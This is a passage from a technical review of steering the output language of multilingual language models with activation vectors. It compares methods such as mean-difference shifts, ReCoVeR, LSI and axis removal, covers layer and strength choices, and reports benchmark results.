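At strength 1 the model translated "that", "is" and "the" but left every noun and every other verb in English. At strength 2 it also replaced "can" and "across", wrongly using "de" (of) for "can". At strength 3 most of the sentence was commas. In Chinese, some content words changed at strength 1, including "girl" (which became the character for "child"), "me" and "town", but "all the way across" stayed in English. At strength 2 no English remained, but the text meant something like "child of of home I am this person's city". At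 strength 3 the particle 的 appeared seven times.

The output scores suggest an explanation. A vector added after the last layer changes a token's score by the same amount at every position. The tokens that gain most are probably those that are very common in the target language, since they make up much of the text used to compute the language mean. In the toy example of the previous section, "chien" started with 3.1 points and gained 2 per unit of strength. Suppose that "de" started at −4, because it makes no sense as an animal's name, but gained 5 per unit. At strength 2, "chien" would still score higher, with 7.1 points to 6. At strength 3, "de" would score higher, with 11 points to 9.1, and it would also have the top score at many other positions, whatever the English word there. Two more layers follow layer 10, so the real sums are more complicated, but the outputs fit this pattern.

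The conversion rate rose steadily with strength, because commas and common words in the target language replaced English ones. Commas don't count as converted tokens, but they raise the rate by reducing the number of English tokens in the denominator. BLEU-1 sometimes rose and sometimes fell. In layers 10 and 11 it was higher for most languages at strength 3, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that the last layers separate language from content better.

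### Substitution, not translation

Even the good outputs are word-by-word substitutions, because the model predicts one token for each input position and can't add, drop or reorder words. French grammar puts "me" before "help", as in the human translation's "m'aider". The shifted model outputs "help me", and the order would still be wrong if it had translated both words.

The model also fills all positions at once, so its choice at one position doesn't depend on its choices at neighboring positions. In the Chinese output at strength 1, both "one" and "who" in "no one who can help me" became the character for "person", so it appears twice in a row. A translator, or a model that writes one token after another, would normally take the first one into account. Liu and colleagues say that the translation quality is not acceptable and that unsupervised translation systems do much better. The results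 support their claim that the vector switches the language and that many of the new tokens are right.

### The same shift on other tasks

If the language vector removes the difference between two languages, it should also help a model apply what it learned in one language to another. The results are mixed. In their second paper of 2020, Liu and colleagues used hidden states from layer 8 to match sentences with their translations on the Tatoeba test set. Shifting by the mean difference improved accuracy in eight of eleven languages, by up to 4.6 points in Arabic, but reduced it in Hindi, Russian and Vietnamese (from 61.0% to 51.5% in Vietnamese). Subtracting each language's own mean helped in none of the eleven, although Libovický and colleagues had found clear gains from it on other sentences. Whether subtraction helps therefore seems to depend on the test set and on the text used to compute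 the means.

For grammatical tasks, Liu and colleagues trained the model on English and tested it on 13 other languages. Both methods improved the labelling of words as nouns, verbs and so on in most languages. Only subtracting the means helped with parsing (finding the grammatical links between the words of a sentence). The comparison was uneven, though, because with subtraction they also removed the English mean during training, so the later layers could adapt. With the shift, they trained the model as usual and changed its hidden states only during testing.

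The earlier paper did the same with XNLI's original task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. Liu and colleagues trained the last six layers on English and shifted the hidden states of the other languages at layer 6, choosing the strength for each language on separate development data. Average accuracy rose from 61.80% to 62.24%. Vietnamese gained 2.3 points, while Spanish and French got slightly worse. Liu and colleagues suspect this is because Spanish and French share many word pieces with English, some with the same meaning, and a single vector moves these as far as all the others.

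### Word vectors without context

*It's not Greek to mBERT* tested a language vector on multilingual BERT's output matrix, which the model also uses to look up its input tokens, without running the model. For each language, the paper drew a random token from each of many sentences of TED talks and averaged the tokens' vectors in this matrix. To translate "dog" into French, it subtracted the English average from the vector of "dog" and added the French one. It then ranked the whole vocabulary, except "dog" itself, by dot product with the result.

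For comparison, they looked up the tokens closest to the unshifted vector of "dog", and also prompted the model with a template of the form "The word 'dog' in French is:" followed by a masked token. The test words came from a dictionary of 1,016 concepts, with English as the source and eleven target languages. Since all the methods work on single tokens, the researchers kept only pairs in which both words are one token. That left 2,851 pairs, about a quarter of the possible total, with between 42 (Korean) and 452 (Spanish) per language.

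| Method | Right word ranked first | Right word in the top 10 | Average rank of the right word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest tokens, no shift | 3.6% | 24.4% | 4,303 |
| Subtract and add language vectors | 10.5% | 46.3% | 2,458 |
| Ask in a template | 44.9% | 70.3% | 243 |

The language vectors nearly tripled the share of right answers and improved the rank of the right word in 89.8% of cases. The template did over four times as well as the vectors. Because it involves no training, the template can only bring out what the model already contains, so multilingual BERT must hold far more knowledge of word translations than the vectors can extract.

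The paper concludes from the gap that the model stores most of this knowledge in a non-linear way. I think the comparison is too limited to support this. Adding a constant is one of the simplest linear operations, and in Libovický and colleagues' retrieval test, a trained matrix did much better than subtracting a constant. A trained matrix might also have closed part of the gap here, but the paper didn't include one in its comparison.

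The gap also doesn't mean that asking is better than steering in general. The template sends the word and the name of the language through all twelve layers, while the shifted vector goes straight from the model's input to its output. A fair comparison would steer the model while it runs, as Liu and colleagues did. The 44.9% also comes from the best of seven templates. Three of the others failed completely, including one worded "How do you say", so small changes in wording matter a great deal in this model.

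### The mean shift in XLM-R

Chang, Tu and Bergen (2022), in *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations*, repeated the shift on a larger scale, with XLM-R and 88 languages. They computed each language mean from about 262,000 tokens of web text and added the difference between two means at one layer at a time, at strength 1. To measure the effect, they checked which language's vocabulary the predicted tokens belonged to. They defined a language's vocabulary as all tokens that occur at least once per million in its text, excluding 945 tokens that nearly all the languages use.

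Without any change, 75% of the predicted tokens were in the source language's vocabulary and 10% were in the target language's, because related vocabularies overlap. Adding the mean difference raised the target share substantially and lowered the source share. Chang and colleagues then made a second change as well. They found the directions in which each language's hidden states vary most, typically 335 of 768, and set the hidden state to the target language's mean in all other directions. With both changes, 47% of the predicted tokens were in the target vocabulary and 21% were in the source vocabulary.

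The second change had about as much effect on its own as the shift did. Chang and colleagues propose that some directions vary a lot in one language and hardly at all in another, perhaps because they encode particular tokens of the first language. Shifting the mean along such a direction leaves that variation in place, and the model may treat it as noise and predict tokens outside the target language. This may also help explain why the plain mean difference converted fewer than half of the tokens into Chinese at strength 1 in multilingual BERT.

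Apart from their means, the languages' hidden states were organised in much the same way. In layers 6 to 11, the remaining difference between two languages was, on average, about as large as the effect of rotating one language's hidden states by less than five degrees. This similarity helps to explain how a constant shift can change the predicted language.

The 47% can't be compared directly with Liu and colleagues' 47.8% for Chinese, because Chang and colleagues keep shared tokens in the count and average over all layers and thousands of language pairs. Results also differ widely between pairs. Chang and colleagues didn't check whether the new tokens were translations of the old ones, so their experiment is evidence only about the switch of language. They studied one model, and 52 of the 88 languages are Indo-European.

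### Encoders since 2025

Recent encoder studies apply the idea mainly to search and sentence matching. A multilingual search engine turns each document into a vector and returns those closest to the query, and many models favour documents in the query's own language. In *SHIFT*, Jang, Hong and colleagues (2026) give an example in which ten of the top 14 results for an English query were in English, although relevant documents existed in 14 languages. They computed mean differences from 533,000 passages with machine translations, then subtracted its language's vector from each non-English document before building the search index.

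The gains depend heavily on the model. Averaged over four test sets, multilingual-e5-large's ranking score (on a scale from 0 to 1) rose from 0.633 to 0.737, while bge-m3's rose only from 0.715 to 0.717. Models that strongly favour the query's language have more to gain. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) reports similarly uneven gains from a related technique, which removes from the vectors everything that a linear classifier could use to identify the language. On 28 tasks of matching sentences with their translations, a few scores rose sharply, one from 0.283 to 0.500. More than half changed by less than 0.01, and none fell by more than 0.01.

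*Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings* (2025) indicates how small the language part of a mean embedding can be. In multilingual-e5-large-instruct, the mean of English text and the mean over ten languages have a cosine similarity of 0.973. Based on the lengths the paper reports, the distance between the two means is 23% of the English mean's length. Including English in the ten languages makes this distance slightly too small, but most of the mean is clearly common to all of them.

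## Steering decoder-only models as they generate text

Unlike the encoders, a decoder-only model such as Llama writes one token at a time, so a language vector affects a long series of choices, each of which depends on the ones before it. In *Activation Addition*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) credit Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) and Hernandez, Li and Andreas (2023) with pioneering the control of models through their activations. Turner and colleagues built on that work by using pairs of prompts to find a direction, which they scaled and added to a running model's activations to change the sentiment, topic or style of its text.

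*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) measures a single step of this process. The researchers computed an English-to-Chinese mean difference from Wikipedia text and added it to the hidden states of English text at layer 16 of Llama 3.1. Over 10,000 tokens, the model's next token was Chinese 59% of the time, in other characters 17% of the time, and in no particular language the remaining 24%. Excluding that last group, about 78% of the tokens were Chinese.

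If a model made ten such choices independently, all ten would be Chinese only 8% of the time, and most of the text would mix languages. In real generation, each Chinese token makes another one more likely, which is probably part of why the methods described below can get more than 90% of lines into the right language.

The same feedback can also ruin an answer. A strong vector may make the model write a very common word of the target language where it doesn't belong, and each repetition makes another one more likely. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) finds that random directions generally fail to switch the language, so the switch isn't just the effect of disturbing the model. But at some of the layers where steering had the most striking effect, the model produced degenerate text instead of switching languages coherently.

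### Which tokens receive the vector

A decoder-only model first runs the whole prompt through its layers and stores the attention keys and values for each position. It then runs each new token through the layers separately, using the stored keys and values to attend to earlier tokens. A researcher can therefore add the vector to the activations of the prompt tokens, the generated tokens, or both.

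If only the prompt tokens receive the vector, the new tokens attend to a shifted prompt, but the vector isn't added to their own hidden states. Kirtane and Huang add the vector only at chosen positions in the prompt. This suits their purpose because they want to make English examples more useful for a question in another language, such as Thai, and don't need to force the language of the answer.

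If only the generated tokens are steered, the answer will usually begin in the source language, because the model predicts its first new token from the last position of the prompt, which has not been shifted. The vector then has to switch the text to the target language after it has started. Sterz and colleagues avoid this problem by steering every input token except the start marker, including the model's own tokens as they become part of the input.

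### The procedure

With a source language *S*, a target language *T* and a language mean for each at every layer, the procedure is as follows.

1. Choose the layers to steer and a strength α.
2. At each chosen layer, compute the mean difference and divide it by its length: $u = (m_T - m_S)/\|m_T - m_S\|$.
3. Run the prompt through the model. At each chosen layer, replace the hidden state *h* of every token except the start marker with $h' = h + \alpha u$.
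4. Optionally, restore the original length by multiplying $h'$ by $\|h\|/\|h'\|$. Pass the result to the next layer.
5. Compute the scores at the last position, choose a token and add it to the text.
6. Run the new token through the layers with the same changes, and go back to step 5 until the model writes its end marker or reaches a length limit.

*Want Better Synthetic Data?* (2026) uses steering to generate text in languages with little data. It calls the division by length in step 2 critical for stable generation, because the same α then produces a shift of the same size at every layer and for every language. The effect on the model can still differ, since a shift of length 1 changes a hidden state of length 10 proportionally much more than one of length 100.

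Restoring the length in step 4 turns the hidden state towards the vector without making it longer. Take a hidden state (3, 4), where the first number carries the language and the second the content. Its length is 5. Adding 2 to the first number gives (5, 4), which has a length of 6.40, and scaling back to 5 gives (3.90, 3.12). The language number has risen by 0.90 instead of 2, and the content number has fallen by 22%. With a strength of 100 instead of 2, the result would be about (5.00, 0.19), leaving almost no content. Restoring the length keeps the hidden state at a size that the later layers normally receive, which Sterz and colleagues suspect is important for preventing collapse, but a vector that is too strong can still remove most of the content.

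The choice of layers also affects the steering strength. *LangFIR* (2026) adds its vectors at one chosen layer, as did the Llama experiment with Chinese above. Sterz and colleagues steer at all layers, which worked best in their test on one model. Each layer passes its input on through the residual stream, so the shifts add up. With α = 0.2 at each of 32 layers, the total would be 6.4 if all the vectors pointed the same way and the layers passed every shift on unchanged. An α that works at one layer can therefore be far too large when applied at all of them.

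### Helping a model obey, and switching it alone

Experiments on generated text use steering for two tasks. In the first, the prompt names the output language, as in a French question that ends with "Answer in German!", and the vector only has to make the model more likely to follow that instruction. In the second, the prompt names no language, and the vector has to overcome the model's tendency to answer in the language of the question.

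A good result on the first task is weaker evidence about the vector, because the instruction also pushes the model toward the target language. But this task is closer to what users need, since users who want an answer in German can ask for one. The second task isolates the vector's effect. *LangFIR* uses a prompt of this kind for translation out of English. The prompt asks for a sentence to be translated "into a target language" but doesn't name the language.

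Sterz and colleagues ran most of their tests of ReCoVeR on the first task. They used three open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, and Google's Gemma 2 2B. Llama officially supports eight languages, including English, and Qwen supports 29. They computed the vectors from FLORES-200 and used 600 machine-translated instructions to choose α for each model. They excluded any setting that made the text unreadable, for example by repeating a word, and kept the one with the best pass rate.

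Three sets of prompts test whether the models answer in the requested language. The cross-lingual part of Marchisio and colleagues' Language Confusion Benchmark has English prompts that ask for an answer in one of 14 other languages. For MultiQ, Sterz and colleagues wrote prompts in seven languages other than English, each with its instruction in the same language. The CrossSum prompts ask for a summary in a different language from the article and cover four language pairs. The table gives the average pass rates, which here means the percentage of lines in the right language.

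| Test | Model | No steering | LSI | ReCoVeR | Trained ReCoVeR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language Confusion Benchmark | Llama 3.1 | 91.0 | 92.9 | 97.9 | 97.0 |
| | Qwen 2.5 | 92.3 | 91.4 | 95.2 | 97.0 |
| | Gemma 2 | 81.8 | 80.0 | 94.5 | 96.6 |
| MultiQ | Llama 3.1 | 33.1 | 33.4 | 93.7 | 91.4 |
| | Qwen 2.5 | 58.0 | 53.4 | 88.1 | 90.9 |
| | Gemma 2 | 35.7 | 41.0 | 76.1 | 83.0 |
| CrossSum | Llama 3.1 | 49.8 | 46.1 | 96.0 | 98.9 |
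| | Qwen 2.5 | 73.7 | 71.4 | 98.1 | 98.0 |
| | Gemma 2 | 51.0 | 50.6 | 85.0 | 88.1 |

With English prompts, ReCoVeR removed about three quarters of the lines in the wrong language for Llama and 70% for Gemma. Llama improved most in Japanese, where its pass rate rose from 78.2% to 97.6%, and Chinese, where it rose from 83.2% to 94.8%. Its Indonesian pass rate stayed near 90%. The other two models also did relatively badly in Indonesian, perhaps because a classifier can easily mistake it for Malay.

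ReCoVeR's gains were larger when the prompt was not in English. When asked to summarise Spanish articles in French, Llama wrote none of its lines in French without ReCoVeR and all of them in French with it. On MultiQ, ReCoVeR raised the share of lines in which Llama followed requests for an English answer from 11.9% to 98.7%. The vector helped less in languages that the models know less well, such as Swahili, where the pass rate reached 72.4% for Llama and only 43.9% for Gemma. Sterz and colleagues report that accuracy on MultiQ also rose on average, so the additional lines in the right language were not empty.

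ReCoVeR did not help in the simplest case, where a user expects an answer in the language they wrote in. On the two tests of this case, the pass rate was slightly lower with the fixed vector than without steering in four of six comparisons. Llama and Qwen had little room to improve, since they already passed in over 98% of lines on the Language Confusion Benchmark. Gemma had more room, but its pass rate for Hindi questions was 67.0% of lines without steering and 66.0% with the vector.

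Yet when an English prompt asked Gemma for Hindi, the vector raised the pass rate from 84.0% to 99.7%. Two differences might explain this. For the English prompts, the vector points from English to Hindi, while for the Hindi prompts it points from the average language to Hindi. Gemma usually errs by falling back on English, and subtracting the average only partly pushes it away from English. The steering strength was also lower for the Hindi prompts, at 0.5 instead of 2. Sterz and colleagues didn't test the two explanations separately.

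### Steering with no language named

Sterz and colleagues also tested prompts that did not request a language, so that only the vector indicated the target. For Llama and Gemma, the vector alone gave a higher pass rate than the instruction alone. They do not report this for Qwen. The instruction was a weak baseline for Llama on MultiQ, where it succeeded in only a third of lines.

Switching the output language took stronger steering than making the model obey a prompt that names a language. The best strength rose from 1 to 2 for Qwen and from 2 to 4 for Gemma. For Llama, Sterz and colleagues write that it "remains" at 1, but their list of settings gives 0.2 for the prompts that name a language, so Llama's strength either rose fivefold or did not change. Across the three models and the tests that don't remove the instruction, the strengths of the fixed vector range from 0.05 to 2, so a strength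 that works in one model is of little use in another. If the models' hidden states differ in size, that would account for some of this fortyfold range.

Leino and Karlgren (2025), in *Controlling Language and Style of Multi-lingual Generative Language Models with Control Vectors*, study the same kind of intervention on challenging questions, in conditions that imitate a deployed system. They find that control vectors, another name for steering vectors, can switch a model's output language and control its style across languages. They call the approach relatively lightweight and effective, but add that its performance in practice depends on several design choices. This fits the spread of strengths in ReCoVeR, and it means that a good result with one setting is weak evidence of how a vector will behave in use.

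### Why LSI depends on English prompts

ReCoVeR followed language steering at inference (LSI), a 2025 method by Xie Yunfan and colleagues. As Sterz and colleagues describe it, LSI first trains a classifier to recognise the language from a hidden state, and keeps only the entries of the hidden state that matter most to the classifier. It then runs the model on prompts that ask for an answer in the target language, once with the instruction alone and once with an added example in that language. The language vector is the average difference between the hidden states from the two runs, taken over only the entries LSI kept. LSI multiplies this vector by a strength factor and adds it as the model generates text.

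The added example counteracts the model's tendency to fall back on English, so the vector mostly captures the change from an English-leaning state to, for example, a German-leaning one. This helps when the prompt is in English. When a user asks in French for a German answer, however, the model tends to answer in French, and the LSI vector has no component that pushes it away from French. ReCoVeR does push it away from French, because it subtracts the French mean. LSI vectors also depend on all the languages the classifier learned, so adding a language means retraining the classifier and recomputing every vector.

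The results on MultiQ agree with this only in part. LSI left Llama's average pass rate at about a third, but the rates for individual languages changed greatly in both directions. The rate fell from 36.7% to 19.9% for answers in German and from 48.1% to 26.1% for Basque, but rose from 11.9% to 61.4% for English. A vector that only counteracted a bias towards English should not help the model write English. In Gemma, LSI more than doubled the rate for German and nearly doubled it for French, but reduced it for Persian from 18.2% to 4.8%. The method seems to be erratic with these prompts, helping with some languages and hurting with others.

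LSI did worse than ReCoVeR in all nine comparisons in the table and also lowered question-answering accuracy. Sterz and colleagues ran LSI themselves, however, and some of the gap may come from their settings. For Gemma, every strength in the original work's range made the model collapse, so they reduced the strength to 0.01.

### A trained correction, and one vector per position

Sterz and colleagues also trained a version of ReCoVeR that adjusts the shift to the hidden state it acts on. For each layer it adds a learned correction to the fixed one:

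$$h_{+} = h' + B A \, [h;\, r_T;\, r_S]$$

The brackets stand for the hidden state and the two language vectors joined into one list. The matrix *A* reduces this list to 32 numbers, and *B* expands these to the size of a hidden state. *B* starts at zero, so before training the method is the same as fixed steering. In a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per hidden state, the two matrices add about 17 million trainable parameters, roughly 0.2% of the total in an 8-billion-parameter model.

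The training set had 4,400 instructions with answers, which Sterz and colleagues translated into 18 languages with GPT-4o. In most examples, the question and the answer were in different languages. The set is small, but fixed steering needs only parallel sentences, not answers.

Training improved on the fixed vector most clearly where the fixed vector had failed. When users wrote in their own language, Gemma's pass rate rose from 88.4% without steering to 98.1% with the trained vector, and to 100% for Hindi. When the prompt asked for a different language, the trained vector did better than the fixed one on every test for Gemma, but worse on two of three tests for Llama. On MultiQ, Llama's pass rate for English answers was 79.5% with the trained vector and 98.7% with the fixed one. Sterz and colleagues conclude that the difference between the two language vectors is already a very good steering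 vector for this task, and that training adds little.

They left four languages of the Language Confusion Benchmark out of the training data: Italian, Korean, Turkish and Vietnamese. They write that the trained version consistently matches or surpasses the fixed vector on unseen languages. This holds for Qwen and Gemma, but in Llama the trained version was worse in all four, by less than two percentage points. With pass rates of 97% or more, there was little room for improvement.

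The researchers originally planned to use a separate vector for each token position, because the first word of an answer might need a different adjustment from the tenth. They averaged the hidden states across sentences at each position instead of over all positions. The pass rate fell in four of six comparisons, by up to 4.6 points, and rose in the other two, by 0.6 and 1.7 points.

Sterz and colleagues attribute the failure to the averaging. The fifth token can be a verb in one sentence and part of a name in another, so the averages at different positions are nearly alike. The positional averages are also noisier than an average over all tokens. If each sentence has 25 tokens, an average at one position uses 1/25 of the data, so its random error is about five times as large.

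### Removing a language axis

Sometimes the problem is a model that drifts into another language partway through a text, which researchers call unintended code-switching. Goncharov, Kondusov and Zaytsev (2025), in *Language steering in latent space to mitigate unintended code-switching*, try to stop this by removing the language from the hidden state. They run parallel sentences through the model and apply principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. Since the sentences have the same content in every language, the main variation should be between languages, and the first direction, *v*, should be a language axis. In the last layers they then change each hidden state to

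$$\tilde{h} = h - s \, (h \cdot v) \, v$$

where *v* has length 1 and *s* is the strength. The dot product $h \cdot v$ measures how far the hidden state lies along the axis. With *s* = 1, the formula sets this to zero and leaves everything at right angles to the axis as it was.

Adding a language vector moves every hidden state by the same amount towards a particular language. Removal subtracts each state's own component along the language axis, which erases a distinction between languages without pushing towards a particular one. The earlier toy model, where "dog" competes with "chien", shows the difference. Its language axis is (−1, 0, 1) divided by √2, and the hidden state is (2.2, 3, 0.1).

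| Change | Hidden state | dog | chien | chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2.2, 3, 0.1) | 5.2 | 3.1 | −2.9 |
| Add the mean difference, α = 1 | (0.2, 3, 2.1) | 3.2 | 5.1 | −0.9 |
| Remove the axis, *s* = 1 | (1.15, 3, 1.15) | 4.15 | 4.15 | −1.85 |
| Reverse the axis, *s* = 2 | (0.1, 3, 2.2) | 3.1 | 5.2 | −0.8 |

After removal, the hidden state still encodes that the animal is a dog, but "dog" and "chien" have the same score, so the choice between them depends on other information, such as language information in other directions or the text so far. When *s* is larger than 1, the hidden state crosses to the other side of the axis, and the model switches language. A negative *s* pushes the hidden state further toward the side it is already on.

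To test the method, Goncharov and colleagues took 1,000 excerpts from TED talks and translated the second half of each from English into another language. They compared the model's next-token prediction for each mixed-language text with its prediction for the fully English text, using Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two predictions are identical. They then checked whether steering reduced the divergence. The results below are for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model.

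| Language mixed with English | Divergence without steering | Divergence with steering | Best *s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 8.94 | 5.19 | −2.9 |
| Russian | 7.78 | 5.43 | −2.2 |
| Spanish | 6.37 | 5.86 | −1.4 |
| Hindi | 8.73 | 8.73 | 0 |

The divergence fell by 42% for Chinese, 30% for Russian and 8% for Spanish. For Hindi, not steering worked best, even though a classifier using only the position along the axis could tell English from Hindi in 98% of cases. An axis that separates two languages well therefore doesn't necessarily control which one the model writes.

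Removing the part of the hidden state along the axis would require *s* = 1, and none of the best strengths has that value. With the formula as printed, *s* = −2.9 makes that part 3.9 times as large. If the experiments used the opposite sign, it would instead reverse that part and nearly double it. Either change could bring the prediction closer to English, depending on where the two languages lie along the axis, because the formula uses the whole hidden state, including the part that all languages share. In both cases, the method that worked pushes the hidden state by an amount that varies from token to token, which is more like adding a vector than erasing the language.

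The experiment also can't show whether a steered model would keep to English over a whole answer, because the researchers made the code-switched text by translation and measured only one predicted token at the end of it. Goncharov and colleagues acknowledge that real code-switching may look different, and that the divergence doesn't measure whether the text is fluent or keeps its meaning. They suggest that the 80% of the divergence that remains on average reflects interactions between language and meaning that no single straight direction can capture.

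## Which layers work, and how strong the push must be

In the Hindi experiment of Goncharov and colleagues, a classifier could tell Hindi from English almost perfectly along an axis that was useless for steering. So researchers may be able to detect the language at a layer without being able to change it there, and a vector that does change the language may still spoil the answer. Detecting the language, changing it, and changing it while keeping the answer intact turn out to work at different depths, though papers often use "language layers" for all three.

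### Where a classifier can detect the language

*CLaS-Bench* trained a linear classifier at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to separate the hidden states of one language from those of the others. From layer 14 of 32 onwards, the classifiers were more than 99% accurate. The cosine similarity between the mean-difference vectors of different languages also fell with depth and was lowest in layers 22 to 32. *CLaS-Bench* concludes that early layers encode features common to all languages and later layers encode language-specific patterns.

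The conclusion about early layers seems too strong to me. A token's hidden state starts as its entry in a lookup table, and Cyrillic tokens rarely occur in English text, so early hidden states should contain plenty of information about the input language. Michaelov, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Language Generation in Multilingual Models*, also summarise earlier research as showing that the input language is most distinct in early layers, the output language is most distinct in late layers, and the middle layers are more neutral. They infer that steering should work best in later layers, but the experiments support this only in part.

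### The sweep over layers and strengths

*CLaS-Bench* added its vectors at one layer at a time and varied the strength. Its vectors all have length 1, so a given strength produces a shift of the same size at every layer. At early layers of Llama, strength 1 was enough for a combined score of forcing and relevance above 80%. Later layers needed progressively more, and strength 5 worked best around layer 20. The pattern was sharper for the vectors from *CLaS-Bench*'s classifiers. Strengths of 1 and 2.5 worked only at very early layers, and layers beyond 10 needed more.

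Strong pushes severely reduced the coherence of the answers at early layers but did little damage at late ones. At layer 20 and strength 5, the setting behind the benchmark's main results for Llama, forcing averaged 83.5% and relevance 85.5%, for a score of 84.5%. That is at most a few points better than a weak push at an early layer. Steering later probably helps mainly because a badly chosen strength does less harm there.

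*CLaS-Bench* suggests that later layers encode language more modularly, so that a vector can change it without disturbing much else. The results for its other model, Aya-Expanse-8B, don't fit this well. The classifiers, neurons and vectors again pointed to the late layers as the most language-specific, but the best setting for the mean difference was layer 4 with strength 10. Forcing averaged 80.7% there and relevance 92.1%, so a strong early push did not ruin the answers. A researcher who picked Aya's layer from the classifier results, or copied it from Llama, would have started far from the best setting.

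*LangFIR* steers Llama 3.1 8B with a small number of sparse features, and its score multiplies how often the model translates into the right language by how good the translations are. The model used the right language most often when the push came in early to middle layers, but the translations were better when it came in middle to late layers, and the combined score was highest in the middle. A push that was too weak did almost nothing, and one that was too strong produced incoherent text in the target language, which a language classifier still counts as a success.

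The last layers are a poor place to steer. In *LangFIR*, both measures declined there. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) tested several models at several layers and strengths, using the same harmonic mean as *CLaS-Bench* to score them. Scores at the latest layer were close to zero for every model at every strength. The paper concludes that raising the strength can't make up for a badly chosen layer.

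### Removing one layer instead of steering one

Sterz and colleagues' method steers all layers at once, so they tested each layer's importance in Qwen 2.5 by switching off the steering in one layer at a time. They measured how much worse the model did on complex questions from the Language Confusion Benchmark in six languages. With all layers steered, 90.5% of lines were in the right language. Leaving out layer 1 or layer 2 caused the largest drops, and leaving out any of layers 22 to 27 also caused large drops. The middle layers mattered less.

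This result can be consistent with *LangFIR*'s, though they look opposite, because the two experiments measure different things. A single-layer sweep measures what a layer can do alone, while leaving a layer out measures what it adds when all the others are steered. Suppose each of layers 10 to 20 could switch the language by itself. Each would score high in the sweep, but removing one from a fully steered model would change almost nothing, because the other ten would still switch the language. So Qwen's middle layers could still work very well alone, despite the small drops when one is left out.

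The importance of layers 1 and 2 is similarly ambiguous. A shift added there stays in the residual stream and can affect every later layer, whereas one added at layer 27 has very few layers left to affect. Removing an early shift therefore also removes its effects on later layers. Sterz and colleagues' explanation is instead that the intermediate layers do the reasoning, in a form biased towards English, so the language matters most in the early and late layers.

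*Strengthening Target-Language Features* (2026) steered one layer at a time with sparse features and also found that two widely separated layers, 6 and 47, gave the largest average gains. But it measured task accuracy rather than language switching. Using the same coefficient, 0.6, for every language and dataset still improved average accuracy on all three test sets, by 4.75, 1.61 and 5.13 percentage points, though three of the nine languages in the second set got worse. One strength may therefore work across languages in the same model, even if it doesn't work across models or layers.

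### Choosing the layer in advance

Sweeping the layers takes a lot of compute, especially with sparse autoencoders, because each layer needs its own. *Multilingual Steering by Design* proposes a rule for picking the layer before training an autoencoder or steering the model. The idea is that a good layer needs both structure that the languages share, so that the model can still write fluently, and differences between them, so that a vector can favour one.

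The rule starts from the vectors described earlier, each language's mean minus the mean of all the others, for 21 languages. At each layer it computes the correlation between every pair of vectors, which gives a table of 21 rows and 21 columns, and then the eigenvalues λ of that table. The largest eigenvalue indicates how much of the variation lies along a single direction. The paper defines

$$f = \frac{\lambda_{\max}}{\sum_k \lambda_k}, \qquad s = 1 - f$$

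and calls *f* multilinguality and *s* separability. The rule selects the depth where the two are equal, which means that *f* crosses 0.5. Since the eigenvalues of such a table always add up to the number of languages, this happens when the largest one is 10.5. If the vectors had nothing in common, *f* would be 1/21, or about 0.05.

The rule selected layers 13 to 15 for Llama-3.1-8B and layers 14 and 23 for Gemma-2-9B. To test this choice, the researchers gave each model an English sentence and an instruction, in one of 20 other languages, to translate it. They then steered the output towards a different one of the 20, for example by pairing a German instruction with an Arabic vector. This makes 380 combinations, tested with about 1,000 sentences per language that the researchers had not used to build the vectors. The table shows the results with autoencoders that they trained on all 21 languages.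 SpBLEU measures overlap with a human translation, and COMET is a trained model's estimate of translation quality.

| Model | Layer | Selected by the rule | Output in steered language | SpBLEU | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6 | no | 54.2% | 4.4 | 39.8 |
| | 13 | yes | 58.2% | 16.1 | 66.3 |
| | 15 | yes | 57.0% | 22.5 | 73.3 |
| | 19 | no | 24.1% | 23.4 | 68.7 |
| | 25 | no | 0.1% | 3.8 | 11.3 |
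| Gemma-2-9B | 6 | no | 0.0% | 1.1 | 4.1 |
| | 14 | yes | 54.4% | 24.8 | 73.6 |
| | 23 | yes | 24.3% | 19.7 | 58.2 |
| | 32 | no | 17.1% | 15.9 | 47.4 |
| | 40 | no | 0.0% | 2.7 | 9.3 |

The rule worked well overall. Layers 13 and 15 gave the best compromise in Llama, and layer 14 was clearly the best in Gemma. The rule's other candidate in Gemma, layer 23, produced fewer than half as many outputs in the right language as layer 14, so a researcher would still have had to test both. In a second test, on summaries in five languages, layer 23 was hardly better than layer 32.

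The test is too narrow to show that the rule can replace a search. It covered only five layers per model, so it doesn't show whether layer 10 or 17 of Llama would have beaten layer 15. The researchers also used the same strength at every layer of a model, 5 for Llama and 100 for Gemma. If later layers need a stronger push, as in the *CLaS-Bench* sweep, then layers 19 and 25 were at a disadvantage. A push of 100 may also have been too strong at Gemma's layer 6 and broken the model.

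The researchers probably computed quality on only some of the outputs, perhaps only those that switched to the right language. At layer 19 of Llama, only 24.1% of outputs were in the steered language, yet SpBLEU was 23.4. The unsteered model scored 31.2 when it translated into the language of its instruction. If the successful switches had scored about that well and the other 76% of outputs near zero, the average would have been about 7 or 8.

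The multilingual autoencoders steer better than publicly available ones, but training on many languages explains little of that advantage. The public autoencoders for Llama got at most 2.4% of the translations into the steered language at any of the five layers, and those for Gemma got 45.0% at layer 14, with a COMET score of 61.8. Autoencoders that the researchers trained on English text alone, with the same settings, did nearly as well as the multilingual ones. At Llama's layer 15, the English-only version had more outputs in the right language (60.9% against 57.0%) and a slightly lower COMET score (71.6 against 73.3). At Gemma's layer 14, the two differed by about two percentage points on language and less than half a point on COMET.

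When the vector matched the language named in the instruction, the pattern changed. In Llama the improvement grew steadily with depth, and in Gemma the earlier layers worked best. The rule therefore applies to switching between languages, but not to keeping a model in the language it is already using.

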